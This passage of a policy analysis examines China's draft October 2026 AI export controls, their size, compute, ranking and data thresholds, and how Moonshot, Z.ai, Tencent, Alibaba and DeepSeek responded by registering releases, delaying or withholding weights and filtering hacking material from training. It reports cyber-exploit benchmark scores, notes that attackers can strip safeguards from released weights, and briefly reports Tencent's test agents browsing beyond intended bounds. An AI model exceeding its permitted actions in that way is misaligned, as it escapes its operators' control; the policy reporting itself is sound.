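The engineer was right that the United States has enough computing power and better models of its own, but the argument leaves out attackers with more resources than a hobbyist and fewer than the US government. These attackers more often lack skill than computing power. Webster points out that when Anthropic used Mythos to find serious flaws, it also had an expert security team and enormous computing resources. A group without such experts would have got limited help from K3, which couldn't complete a full exploit on the hardest test. K3's limited ability was therefore a better reason to allow its publication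 than its size, and a more capable model of the same size would be more dangerous to publish. Moonshot seems to have reached a similar view by October. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company removed hacking material that month from the training of K3.1 Pro, a successor in the same size class.

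## The draft export catalogue of October 2026: which models it would restrict

On 16 October 2026 the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48, which proposes adding 40 technologies to the export catalogue. If the ministries adopt the list, a company will need a licence to send abroad the weights of any unpublished model with at least 2 trillion parameters, a threshold Kimi K3 already exceeds. The same will apply to smaller models that rank among the world's ten best. The Commerce Ministry has promised that companies publishing their models will get the licence almost automatically, so the effect on open releases depends on whether it keeps that promise.

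### What is in force and what is still a draft

The proposed list covers 40 technologies, of which 23 are for AI, 12 for solar power and five for biomedicine. The ministries would prohibit exports of 14 and restrict exports of the other 26. They invited comments until 15 November, and nobody needs a licence under the new entries until the ministries adopt them.

Since the day of the announcement, however, companies have had to register exports of any of the 40 technologies in advance. This requirement lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect and covers the 14 technologies that the ministries want to prohibit. Until then, a company can still export one of those 14 after registering the export, unless the existing catalogue or another law forbids it.

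In an explanation reprinted in full by IT之家 (2026), a Chinese technology news site, the Commerce Ministry called the revision a routine part of managing technology trade and said it wasn't aimed at any country. The ministry also said it had consulted research institutes, industry bodies and the main companies beforehand, which fits the reports of its meetings over the summer.

Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors told The Straits Times that the proposal was "more than routine maintenance", because it targets industries in which China has a growing edge. The registration duty supports his view. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision in which the ministries made companies register exports while the list was still a draft. It thinks Beijing wants the registration data to help decide what to license.

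### The 23 AI entries

The ministries would prohibit the export of six of the AI technologies and restrict the export of 17. *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Akin, describes the technologies by group.

| Group | Export prohibited | Licence required |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Models trained on "core data" and offered as a service | Models trained on "important data" and offered as a service; core technology of very large or leading models |
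| AI agents | High-performance agents for critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems | Planning, cooperation between agents, tool use and strategic decision-making above set thresholds |
| Hacking | Technology that writes malicious code and alters it to avoid detection | AI-assisted discovery of security holes above set benchmarks |
| Detecting fakes and hiding information | Detectors of AI-generated content with at least 95% accuracy and recall, for risks from data leaving China | Detectors with at least 98% accuracy and recall; advanced methods of hiding information in images and video |
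| Speech and language | None | Voice identification and translation of Chinese and minority languages above set thresholds |
| Chips | None | Certain designs for AI processors and memory chips |
| Computing clusters | None | Methods for connecting and coordinating more than 10,000 AI accelerators |

Restrictions on detectors can depend on their intended use. The draft would prohibit the export of a detector with 95% accuracy and recall (the share of fakes it catches) if its main purpose is to protect data crossing China's border. A more accurate detector for general use would only need a licence.

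ChinaTalk sees the entries on frontier models, chips and clusters mainly as a way to protect intellectual property, and those on training data, hacking and minority languages mainly as a matter of state security. It places those on detectors and agents in between. The Wall Street Journal's sources described both motives in the summer, when they spoke of attacks and lost trade secrets. Xi Jinping linked the two in a 2020 speech quoted by ChinaTalk, saying that protecting intellectual property bears on national security.

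The size and ranking tests matter most to a company that wants to publish a model, because they apply even if the model is harmless and was trained entirely on public data.

### Three tests for a model's core technology

The entry on core technology applies to a large model that meets any one of three conditions:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ FLOP;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the global top ten on certain public evaluations at the time of export.

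Core technology includes the model's weights and key checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. It also includes the underlying source code, the model's design, and methods for training it efficiently or running it faster. A company could therefore need a licence to send its training code to a foreign partner, even if it kept the weights in China.

#### Training compute

Researchers commonly estimate the compute used to train a language model with a short formula:

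training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

For each token, the computer does about two operations per active parameter to calculate the model's prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. Take a hypothetical model with 100 billion active parameters and 30 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × 100 billion × 30 trillion = 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is less than a fifth of the limit. The formula leaves out later stages such as reinforcement learning, in which the model is trained on the results of its own attempts at tasks, so the real total would be higher. But even twice the estimate would be far below 10²⁶.

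Kimi K3 has about 104 billion active parameters, so by the same formula Moonshot would have had to train it on roughly 160 trillion tokens to reach the limit. ChinaTalk reports that no released Chinese model had reached the limit by 20 October, and that the largest Chinese training runs were around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. xAI's Grok 4 would be at five times the limit.

The same threshold appeared in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, in the export rule for closed weights that Washington withdrew in 2025, and in California's law on frontier models. The Chinese ministry said it had taken international practice into account. Copying the threshold makes China's rule look familiar abroad, but the rule restricts no Chinese model at present and will start to matter only when Chinese companies get several times more computing power.

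#### Parameters

Four Chinese models already exceed the size threshold of 2 trillion parameters, according to ChinaTalk: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Meituan and Xiaomi have models near or above 1 trillion, and ChinaTalk expects their next releases to pass the threshold. The Straits Times reports that Alibaba said in September it planned models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

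A limit on total parameters suits Chinese models better than one on training compute. A model built from many experts, like K3, can be very large and still need fairly little computing to train, so measuring compute underestimates it. But a developer could stay under a parameter limit by stopping at 1.9 trillion, and a smaller model with better training might be more capable than one that needs a licence.

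#### Global ranking

The ranking test could apply to such a model, but it's the vaguest of the three. According to ChinaTalk's translation, it relies on evaluations by "mainstream" testing organisations in China and abroad and by large industrial platforms. They can rank models by overall performance, specialised skills, worldwide usage, safety or training efficiency, and the draft adds "or others". The draft doesn't name any testing organisations, and different organisations often rank the same models differently.

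Under a literal reading of the draft, a model would qualify with one high rank on one list. K3's first place for front-end coding would be enough, even if the model were mediocre at everything else. A cheap and popular model could qualify on usage alone. An unusually safe model could qualify on its safety ranking, which would give developers a reason to avoid the top of that ranking.

The phrase "at the time of export" causes more trouble, because a model might need a licence in November but not in March, once ten newer models have overtaken it. A model that nobody outside the company has used has no public rank. Moonshot offered K3 through its own service for eleven days before publishing the weights, which gave testers time to rank it. But a company that published the weights on the first day could argue that its model was not in any top ten when it left China. The ministry will have to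 close this gap in the final text or settle such cases one at a time.

### Models trained on sensitive data

Some press reports combine the rules on training data with the rules on size. The Straits Times described the restricted models as those trained on important data that also have at least 2 trillion parameters or a top-ten rank. Under that reading, the controls would be much narrower, because a company could publish a model of any size without a licence as long as it hadn't trained the model on important data.

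The annex to the announcement lists the data and size conditions as separate entries. National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) and Akin describe them that way, and Boston 25 News' *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, an Associated Press report, also separates the two conditions. A model with 3 trillion parameters would therefore need a licence even if its developer had used only public web pages, while a model with 20 billion parameters could need one because of its training data.

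The two entries on training data use classes from China's data security rules. A model trained on "core data", the most sensitive class, would be banned from export. One trained on "important data" would need an export licence, with two exceptions.

One exception is for important data that anyone can lawfully obtain in public. The other applies if important data make up no more than 0.1% of the training data. Jincheng Tongda & Neal explain that the company must then also meet three further conditions:

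- the data must not have substantially improved the model's ability to help with research on core technologies in the field concerned;
- the company must have taken the necessary security measures;
- the model must not reproduce the important data in its answers.

If the ministry counts tokens, the 0.1% limit would let a model trained on 30 trillion tokens include up to 30 billion tokens of important data, enough for a very large collection of industrial or medical records. The other three conditions would therefore probably decide many cases. The last of them is hard to guarantee, because a language model can memorise passages that appeared only a few times in its training data, and testers can't try every question that might make the model repeat them.

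A model that qualifies for either exception would still need a licence if it met one of the other tests. For example, a model with 3 trillion parameters and 0.05% important data would be exempt from the catalogue's entry on data but would need a licence because of its size.

The data entries would apply even if the training data never left China. Suppose a Chinese company trains a model on restricted geological surveys and sends only the weights to a customer in Brazil. The usual data export rules cover the surveys, but the draft catalogue would also control the model trained on them. Both entries describe models "provided as services" after training, so a developer that only published weights might argue that the entries don't apply. The ministry would have little reason to accept this, since publishing the weights reveals more about a model than offering it as a service does.

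### Hacking skills and AI agents

The draft also contains entries based on what an AI system can do. One would prohibit exports of technology that uses AI to write malicious code, adapt it and hide it from security software. According to Akin, the entry applies to technology that meets certain thresholds and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. The ministry said such tools could harm the national security of China and other countries if criminals or other non-state groups obtained them.

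The draft would put technology that uses AI to find security holes in the restricted class. Jincheng Tongda & Neal attribute the milder treatment to its use in both defence and attack, since companies look for holes in their own software much as attackers do. Restriction is more practical than the outright ban Huang Li proposed.

The boundary is hard to apply to a general model such as K3, which turned known flaws in the Chrome browser into partial attacks in the British and American tests. A more capable successor might write complete ones. If officials classed such a model as malicious-code technology, the company could not publish it or get a licence, but it could apply for an automatic licence if they classed it as a large model.

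The wording gives some support to the stricter reading, because the malicious-code entry depends partly on what the technology can attack. Officials have not indicated that they plan to apply it to general models. The ministry said that companies could still export the vast majority of AI technologies freely and that most entries had specific technical thresholds. But this entry gives Beijing its most direct legal basis for blocking a model whose hacking ability makes it dangerous.

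The entries on agents depend more on what the agent is for. Ordinary agent technology would need a licence if it met thresholds for skills such as planning a task, using tools or working with other agents. Jincheng Tongda & Neal list task depth, accuracy and success rate among the measures. An agent that met those thresholds would be banned from export if its developer had designed it specifically or mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. A coding agent for the general market would not fall under the ban just because a ministry also used it.

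### When foreign use counts as an export

Even if a model meets one of these tests, its developer may not need a licence for every foreign customer. According to the ministry, that depends on whether restricted technology leaves China.

The ministry excludes API access, apps, websites and online software from the controls on large models because foreign customers of an online service never receive the weights. This is much milder than some ideas reported in July, when officials were discussing limits on foreign access to closed models as well. A company can keep selling its best model abroad as a service even if it can't get permission to export the weights.

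The location of the servers still matters. National Law Review warns that moving restricted weights to computers abroad needs separate analysis, even if customers there only use an API. The ministry said that installing a restricted model overseas is an export, but that a company may get an automatic licence if it uses its own cloud abroad or if the risk is similarly easy to control. It didn't say whether rented space in another company's cloud would qualify. This matters to Z.ai, which sells its models through Amazon Web Services, according to The Straits Times.

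The ministry also excludes "lightweight" models that run on a user's own device, such as a phone or laptop, but it hasn't defined "lightweight". Jincheng Tongda & Neal suggest that a compressed or distilled model may use different technology and pose less risk than the full model, but they warn companies not to rely on the product's label.

### K3 and a larger successor

The draft would treat K3 and a future model very differently. K3's 2.8 trillion parameters put it above the size limit, but Moonshot published the weights in July, and the draft exempts AI technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. The exemption covers only what Moonshot made public, so the company could still need a licence to export its private training code, unpublished checkpoints, or a new version of K3 adapted for one foreign customer.

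If Moonshot trained a successor to K3 with 5 trillion parameters and kept the same share of them active, the model would use about 186 billion for each token. With 30 trillion tokens of training text, the formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a third of the compute limit. The model would still need a licence because of its size.

| What the developer does | K3's published weights | Unpublished model with 5 trillion parameters |
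|---|---|---|
| Sells API access from servers in China | No licence | No licence |
| Puts a lightweight version on users' devices | No licence | No licence, but "lightweight" is undefined |
| Runs it on the developer's own cloud abroad | No licence | Licence, possibly automatic |
| Installs it on a foreign customer's servers | No licence | Licence |
| Publishes the weights for everyone | Already public | Licence, with automatic approval proposed |

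Under the last two rows, if Moonshot installed the larger model on the servers of one bank in Singapore, it would probably have to go through the ordinary two-stage procedure for restricted technology, which can take 45 working days. Oddly, it could use the faster automatic procedure to release the same weights publicly, and the bank could then download them.

The arrangement makes it easier to give a model to everyone than to one known bank, which makes more sense as industrial policy than as a policy aimed mainly at preventing attacks. Private sales abroad transfer valuable technology to a particular foreign company, while open publication brings the users and influence that Beijing wants. The ministry has also promised easier exports for joint projects between members of the new Chinese-led AI organisation. That preference can help with private transfers but makes no difference to public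 uploads, which reach members and non-members alike.

### The licence for a first release

The exemption for published technology would not cover the first release of an open-weight model. National Law Review notes that "a first release is not 'already public.'" A new model becomes public only when the company publishes it, and publishing it is the act that would need the licence.

The Commerce Ministry said that open-source releases would get an automatic licence. They came first on its list of such exports, followed by Chinese companies' own computing centres abroad, chip production overseas, joint research using foreign resources, and work on international standards. The ministry described this as *ji bao ji chu*, which roughly means that a company files and the export goes ahead. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* translates the phrase as letting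 exports "proceed upon registration".

If the ministry runs the system this way, a company will have to fill in a form before it publishes a large model, and little else will change. The ministry has good reason to take this approach, because it presented support for open source as one of the two aims of the AI entries, and a long delay for a popular model would quickly undermine that message.

But companies would still have to apply for an automatic licence, and National Law Review notes that the ministry has yet to define the procedure and conditions for getting one. Jincheng Tongda & Neal advise companies not to treat the promised relief as an exemption already in force. In the Chinese text, the ministry promises only to "basically" achieve immediate approval, which leaves room for exceptions.

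The ministry could withhold approval for a model without banning open source in general. It could ask for more information and let the planned release date pass. It could also decide that the model doesn't qualify as open source. That question would have arisen with K3, whose licence has commercial conditions. Or it could classify the model under a prohibited entry, such as the one on core data or malicious code, where the automatic procedure isn't available.

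The draft would also give the ministry advance notice of releases it now learns about from the news. Once a company applied for a licence, officials would know that it planned to publish a large model and could ask security experts to examine it first. After what happened to Manus's founders, a quiet request to delay the release could work even if the company were legally entitled to its licence.

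Companies have a reason to publish before the final catalogue takes effect. ChinaTalk points out that large models released by then would count as public technology and would not need a licence. This could lead to a burst of releases, followed by closer control of later ones.

Beijing could temporarily block exports of a specific model before it finalizes the catalogue. According to Mondaq, Article 20 of the revised Foreign Trade Law allows the Commerce Ministry, with State Council approval, to temporarily restrict or prohibit exports of particular technologies even if they are not in the catalogue.

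### What companies must register now

A company has to register before exporting one of the 40 technologies if it does any of the following:

- transfers ownership of the technology to someone abroad, for example by selling a patent or other intellectual property;
- licenses technology in China for use abroad, for example by licensing model weights;
- lets the owner or actual controller of technology in China change to a foreign person or company;
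- exports the technology in another way that the Commerce Ministry has specified.

Companies must judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list. They must register through the ministry's online system, even for exports that had begun but were not complete on 16 October. According to ChinaTalk, they must state on the form who will receive the technology, who will use it and for what, and its secrecy grade.

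National Law Review describes registration as a filing that doesn't need the ministry's approval. It doesn't replace any permission a company needs under other rules. It is still stricter than the normal treatment of freely exportable technology, because the interim rule has the company notify the ministry before the export. Normally, the company files its export contract within 60 days after the contract takes effect.

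The four triggers don't mention open-source publication, but the second probably applies, because an open licence allows people abroad to use technology from China. The form also has a space for exports without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may be meant for open-source releases and for code that companies share within a group. The older licensing procedure requires a signed contract, so the new space is an early sign that the ministry is adapting its system to public uploads. DeepSeek and MiniMax registered before publishing models that month, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*.

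Akin nevertheless considers it unsettled which activities companies must register. Foreign investment is one difficult area. National Law Review notes that a minority stake doesn't trigger registration by itself if ownership and actual control stay the same, but special rights that come with the shares might. The announcement doesn't define "actual controller" or mention variable interest entities, the contractual structures through which many Chinese technology companies raise money abroad without selling foreigners direct ownership. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) suggests that a transfer to a foreign-owned subsidiary inside China might count as well.

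The comment period ended on 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have issued a final catalogue by early December. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's analysis, posted on 3 December, calls the list a consultation draft, although the analysis seems to have been written before the comment deadline. The ministries have given no date for the final version, and registration will continue until it takes effect. The ministries can still change the thresholds, define "open source" for the automatic licence, or set conditions for a first release.

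## How Chinese developers responded: registrations, withheld weights and reduced cyber skills

Chinese companies kept publishing large models after the draft of 16 October 2026. DeepSeek and MiniMax completed their registrations within a week, and on 4 November Moonshot published a model as large as Kimi K3. But Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba removed hacking material from the training of their newest models, and Alibaba withheld the weights of its new flagship. There is no public evidence that officials ordered any of this. The companies may have acted for commercial reasons, out of concern about misuse, or because they could guess what Beijing wanted.

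### The first two registrations

Late on 22 October, six days after the duty began, state broadcaster CCTV's commentary account, Yuyuan Tantian, disclosed that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered. It said they had also completed the procedures for open-sourcing models and licensing them for use overseas, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026). The Standard's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* reports that neither company immediately answered Reuters' questions. The next day MiniMax said it had registered the open-source release and overseas licensing of "some recently released and upcoming models", according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*.

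The Chinese post described a registration, which English headlines overstated as "approval". The interim rule doesn't require the ministry to approve registrations.

Exame's *DeepSeek e MiniMax concluem registro para exportar IA* (2026) points out that the announcement named no model versions, destination countries or individual documents. The announcement also didn't specify whether the ministry had set conditions, or what a company should enter as the recipient when anyone in the world can download the model. The most informative detail is MiniMax's mention of "upcoming" models, which means the ministry now hears about some releases before they happen. But a company that registers an unfinished model can't tell officials much about what the model will be able to do.

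Yuyuan Tantian used the news to argue that the catalogue defines boundaries and doesn't simply restrict exports. An account with that message had good reason to publicise two quick successes and leave out any companies still waiting. Investors took the news as a good sign for other developers too. The Chinese-language newspaper World Journal reported that on 23 October MiniMax's shares rose almost 17% and those of Zhipu, which the post hadn't named, rose more than 8%.

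In ifeng's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026), the founder of one AI startup said that smaller companies had held back abroad because they had to judge for themselves what the rules allowed, but that they now had an example to follow.

Larger developers knew more in advance. UDN's *DeepSeek和MiniMax 完成AI模型出海登記* cites two lawyers at the Beijing firm Dacheng who compared the October text with a first version from a few months earlier. They found that the ministries had adjusted some AI entries as the technology advanced and accepted several suggestions from companies. A leading developer could therefore have started adapting its models to the rules well before the public saw them.

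### GLM-5.3 and a two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights. It said the model had become so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company needed two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

The GLM-5.3 weights were released on 28 August, seven weeks before the ministries published the draft. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), a German report from 29 August, says they had been on Hugging Face since the day before. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026), from 22 October, cites the US government for a release two weeks after the August launch, although its headline suggests the weights came out in October.

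In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai writes that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" during post-training, the stage after a model's initial training on a large body of text. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2. It scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws, slightly above Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It was weaker at turning flaws into attacks, which ExploitBench tests. It scored 54.4% there, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2, but the two American models scored above 76%.

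GLM-5.3 came closer to the frontier in Anthropic's own tests. EconoTimes reports that it completed a full attack in 50 of 410 ExploitBench attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Claude Mythos Preview, an early version of the model that had worried Chinese officials in the summer. Kimi K3 had completed no full attacks in the British and American tests in July. CAISI, which combined several tests, put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the American frontier.

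Beijing thus let Z.ai publish a model that came close to Mythos Preview on at least one demanding test. GLM-5.3 also needs much less hardware than K3. A compressed version needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory, according to KIberblick, so it could fit on three common 80-gigabyte accelerators. That is about a sixth of the memory K3's weights take up. If officials tolerated K3 because few people could run it, that reason was much weaker for GLM-5.3.

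The delay did help defenders. Z.ai spent it testing the model with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The company also warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published the weights, Ding and Anderson reported in Bloomberg on 17 November. Z.ai says GLM-5.3 found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects and rates 1,097 of them as medium to high severity, according to IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell’AI* (2026). But two weeks is little time to fix so many flaws, and an attacker with the weights can remove any safeguards the company added.

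The licence also requires companies that host the model for others to pass a security review by Z.ai if their revenue exceeds a threshold. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, the threshold is so high that the clause affects only the largest cloud companies. The clause does not stop an attacker who downloads the model.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the removal of hacking material

Moonshot opened Kimi K3.1 Pro to API customers on 23 October, a week after the draft. It promised the weights by 4 November and published them that day, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The model's 2.8 trillion parameters exceed the draft's size limit, so Moonshot should have had to register the release first. Neither Metro Libre nor IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* mentions a registration.

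According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot found hacking material in the practice tasks for reinforcement learning and in the text used for mid-training, when a developer continues a model's training on more carefully chosen material. Moonshot removed the hacking material from both and kept the general programming material.

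To measure the effect, Moonshot compared K3.1 Pro with a similar version trained without these precautions. Both had to find and exploit software flaws in a controlled environment. The unfiltered version scored 90.5% and K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%. K3 had scored 33% on the same test, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Filtering doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but K3.1 Pro still had about five-sixths of the unfiltered version's improvement over K3.

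| Model | ExploitBench | Moonshot's own hacking test |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 32% | 33% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | 57.1% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 74.7% | 81.0% |
| Similar version of K3.1 Pro, unfiltered | No score | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | No score | 85.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.0% | No score |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | No score |

The ExploitBench score for K3 comes from CAISI and the other figures come from the developers, who may have run the tests differently. Even so, K3.1 Pro is clearly much better at hacking than K3, although Moonshot filtered its training. K3.1 Pro also scores higher than GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had considered dangerous enough to delay.

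When Moonshot introduced K3.1 Pro, it said it aims "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to The Indian Express. The best closed models set that frontier, so under this standard Moonshot can publish more dangerous models as American companies improve theirs. The standard makes sense if the main worry is a well-funded government that already has access to the best models. It gives less protection against criminals who can't get those models and rely on what they can download.

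### What filtering can and cannot prevent

Filtering training data suits open-weight models because it happens before the company releases the weights and loses control of them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that because of this loss of control, developers of open-weight models have to do more during training to limit misuse. An attacker can train away a model's refusals, but if the model never learned a skill, the attacker needs suitable data, computing power and expertise to add it.

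The method has limits, and K3.1 Pro illustrates several of them.

- Moonshot built the model on K3, according to IT之家, so filtering the later stages probably left in place whatever K3 had learned earlier.
- Good programmers can often work out how to exploit a flaw without having studied hacking, and the same may be true of models. Moonshot kept K3.1 Pro's general programming skills because customers pay for them. Z.ai's surprise at GLM-5.3 suggests that hacking skill can grow as a by-product of other training.
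- An attacker can give the model hacking manuals to read as it works, or train it further on public examples.
- An attacker can also let the model try again. If attempts were independent, two tries would raise an 81% chance of success to 96%. The real gain would be smaller, because a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same hard problems.

Moonshot's test also covers only part of an attack, so filtering could have a larger or smaller effect on other tasks, such as hiding from security software or moving through a company's network. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that filtering balances cost and effectiveness well but that no current method can remove all the risk.

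Filtering is most useful against people who lack both hacking skills and the means to retrain a large model. A well-equipped group could probably recover much of the lost 9.5 points. If Beijing's main worry is such a group attacking Chinese systems, filtering doesn't settle whether to publish the model.

### Tencent's Hy4

Tencent released Hy4 on 4 November, the day Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights. Tencent had limited Hy4's security training to defensive uses, such as finding software flaws and helping to fix them. It left out material on building hacking tools, breaking into systems and testing them for weaknesses, according to Sunil and Baptista in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*.

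The Straits Times' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* calls Hy4 an open-source model, but Sunil and Baptista's fuller account says Tencent planned to publish the weights later, with a report on its safety tests. Tencent's security staff had found no sign that the model made break-ins easier or gave meaningful help with harmful biological experiments. Outsiders can check this better once they have the weights and the report. Unlike Moonshot, Tencent gave no figure in these accounts for how much hacking skill the filtering removed.

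Tencent counts finding security flaws as defensive, but the draft catalogue would require an export licence for AI that does so above certain benchmarks. A developer could therefore follow Tencent's approach and still produce a model that would need a licence.

Tencent had other reasons to be careful. In October it disclosed that AI agents it was using to test other companies' models had browsed the web in unintended ways. Researchers said agents linked to its cloud service had looked for information on Alibaba's map service. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said at a Hong Kong event in November that models would become good enough at hacking to do real harm, and that their biological ability would soon follow.

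### Alibaba's switches between open and closed flagships

Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November without publishing its weights. The company promised smaller open models from the same series but gave no names, sizes, licence or date, according to TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* (2026).

Alibaba had closed flagship models before the draft, though its decision to close Qwen4-Max looks like a reaction to it. The Decoder's *Alibaba launches Qwen3-Max, its largest and most capable AI model to date* reported in September 2025 that customers could use Qwen3-Max only through Alibaba's services. In early 2026, the company also kept the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 closed, after its managers and engineers had argued about API revenue. It then changed course and published Qwen3.8-Max. Qwen4-Max has the same 2.4 trillion parameters as Qwen3.8-Max, so size alone doesn't explain why Alibaba closed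 it.

Commercial reasons explain the pattern well. If Alibaba publishes a flagship model's weights, any cloud company can run the model and compete for the same customers without paying to train it. Keeping the model closed lets Alibaba earn all the API revenue and sell those customers storage, databases and other cloud services. Alibaba also has the means to serve these customers. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, wants 20 gigawatts of data centre capacity worldwide by 2032, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*.

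Qwen4-Max uses 25% fewer parameters per token than Qwen3.8-Max, which makes it cheaper to run. Alibaba charges $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, while Moonshot charges $2 and $10 for K3.1 Pro. A company that competes on price needs many customers on its own servers, and keeping the model closed stops other hosts from undercutting its prices.

Alibaba had tried a compromise for Qwen3.8-Max. Webster notes that the company followed Moonshot in asking outside hosts for a share of their revenue. Moonshot's licences for K3 and K3.1 Pro require large companies that sell access to the models to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot.

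A revenue share is worth more to Moonshot than to Alibaba. Moonshot had so little capacity in July that it turned away new subscribers, so an outside host may pay it for customers it couldn't have served. When another company hosts Alibaba's model, Alibaba may lose a customer for all its cloud services, and a share of the model fees wouldn't make up for that. Neither company earns anything from a large firm that downloads a model for its own use. These drawbacks could explain why Alibaba returned to a closed flagship, although it hasn't publicly explained its reasons in detail.

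Alibaba also filtered hacking material from Qwen4-Max's training data and added safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, according to Mint's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max AI model*. A closed model needs such filtering less than an open one does. Alibaba may want protection against customers who get around the safeguards, or it may want the option to publish the model's weights later.

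### Business decisions and official instructions

When a company keeps a model closed, outsiders can't tell from that alone whether it was under official pressure or wanted more API revenue. The company's explanation isn't reliable either, because it may cite safety in both cases. More useful evidence includes what the company did before the rules changed and what competitors do under the same rules.

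Alibaba's decision to withhold Qwen4-Max's weights looks commercial. It had been withholding the weights of flagship models since 2025, and Moonshot published the weights of a slightly larger model, K3.1 Pro, twelve days before Qwen4-Max came out. The two models are about equally good at programming. Alibaba reported scores of 75.7% for Qwen4-Max and 75.5% for K3.1 Pro on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering. Officials could have blocked only Alibaba from publishing weights, but they would have needed a reason to treat the smaller model more strictly.

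Alibaba's foreign sales are also evidence against a secret ban on sending the weights abroad. TecAdmin lists API prices for Singapore and Virginia, and if Alibaba runs the model on its own servers there, the weights have already left China. But a regional price doesn't prove where the servers are. Officials could also let a company run the model in its own data centres abroad while forbidding it to publish the weights, since the draft treats the two separately.

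Z.ai's delay is harder to interpret. The company took part in the Commerce Ministry's meetings in early summer, so officials could have asked for the two-week delay. But Z.ai announced the delay itself, gave a plausible reason that its test scores support, and published on schedule. An official who wanted to stop the release would probably have needed more than two weeks or given no release date.

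The evidence of government influence is strongest for the filtering. Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba all announced it between 24 October and 16 November, shortly after the ministries proposed a ban on exporting technology that writes malicious code. A company that removes hacking material can more easily argue that the ban would not cover its model. Ding and Anderson link the companies' changes to this proposal and to the NDRC's promise of new safety standards in early November.

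The draft rules could influence a company without any instruction from officials, because a company that has read them can work out what would make approval easier. The largest developers had also discussed the rules with officials for months. Moonshot could hardly have filtered and retrained K3.1 Pro in the week after the draft came out, but it could have started earlier because it knew what was coming, so the timing is less informative than it first appears. The company could equally have acted out of concern about AI-driven attacks, which were in the news that autumn, or to reassure foreign customers.

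DeepSeek is a partial exception. Its V4.1 Flash scored higher than K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's hacking test, and Ding and Anderson don't include DeepSeek among the companies that reduced their models' offensive skills. The version Moonshot tested has 1017 in its name, which may stand for 17 October, the day after the draft. It is unclear from the state-media post whether this was the model DeepSeek registered. If it was, the ministry registered a model that was better at hacking than the deliberately weakened K3.1 Pro, and did not make filtering a condition for registration.

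A company acting against its own interests would be clearer evidence of an official instruction. Moonshot depends on open releases for attention and outside computing power, so if it withheld the weights of its next flagship model without explanation, that would be stronger evidence than anything Alibaba has done. A missed release date would also be evidence, especially if several companies missed theirs at once. Tencent has promised Hy4's weights and Alibaba has promised smaller Qwen4 models, but neither gave a date, so even a long wait would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary delay.

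## Attacks carried out with Chinese models, and what would follow if China were the target

Hackers already use Chinese models to break into organisations around the world. In the best documented cases, the attackers worked from China or spoke Chinese, and most of the known victims were outside China. One hacker used DeepSeek to try to attack a Chinese organisation in May 2026, but no such attack in these cases is known to have succeeded because of a Chinese model. Analysts discuss a damaging attack of that kind more than any other event that might lead Beijing to hold back a release.

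### The Vapor Panda campaign

On 29 October 2026 the American security company CrowdStrike published *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign*, a report on a hacking group that it has tracked since 2021. It places the group in China, and The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) calls the hackers state-sponsored. Their choice of targets supports that description. Over 11 days from 17 October, they went after more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, including:

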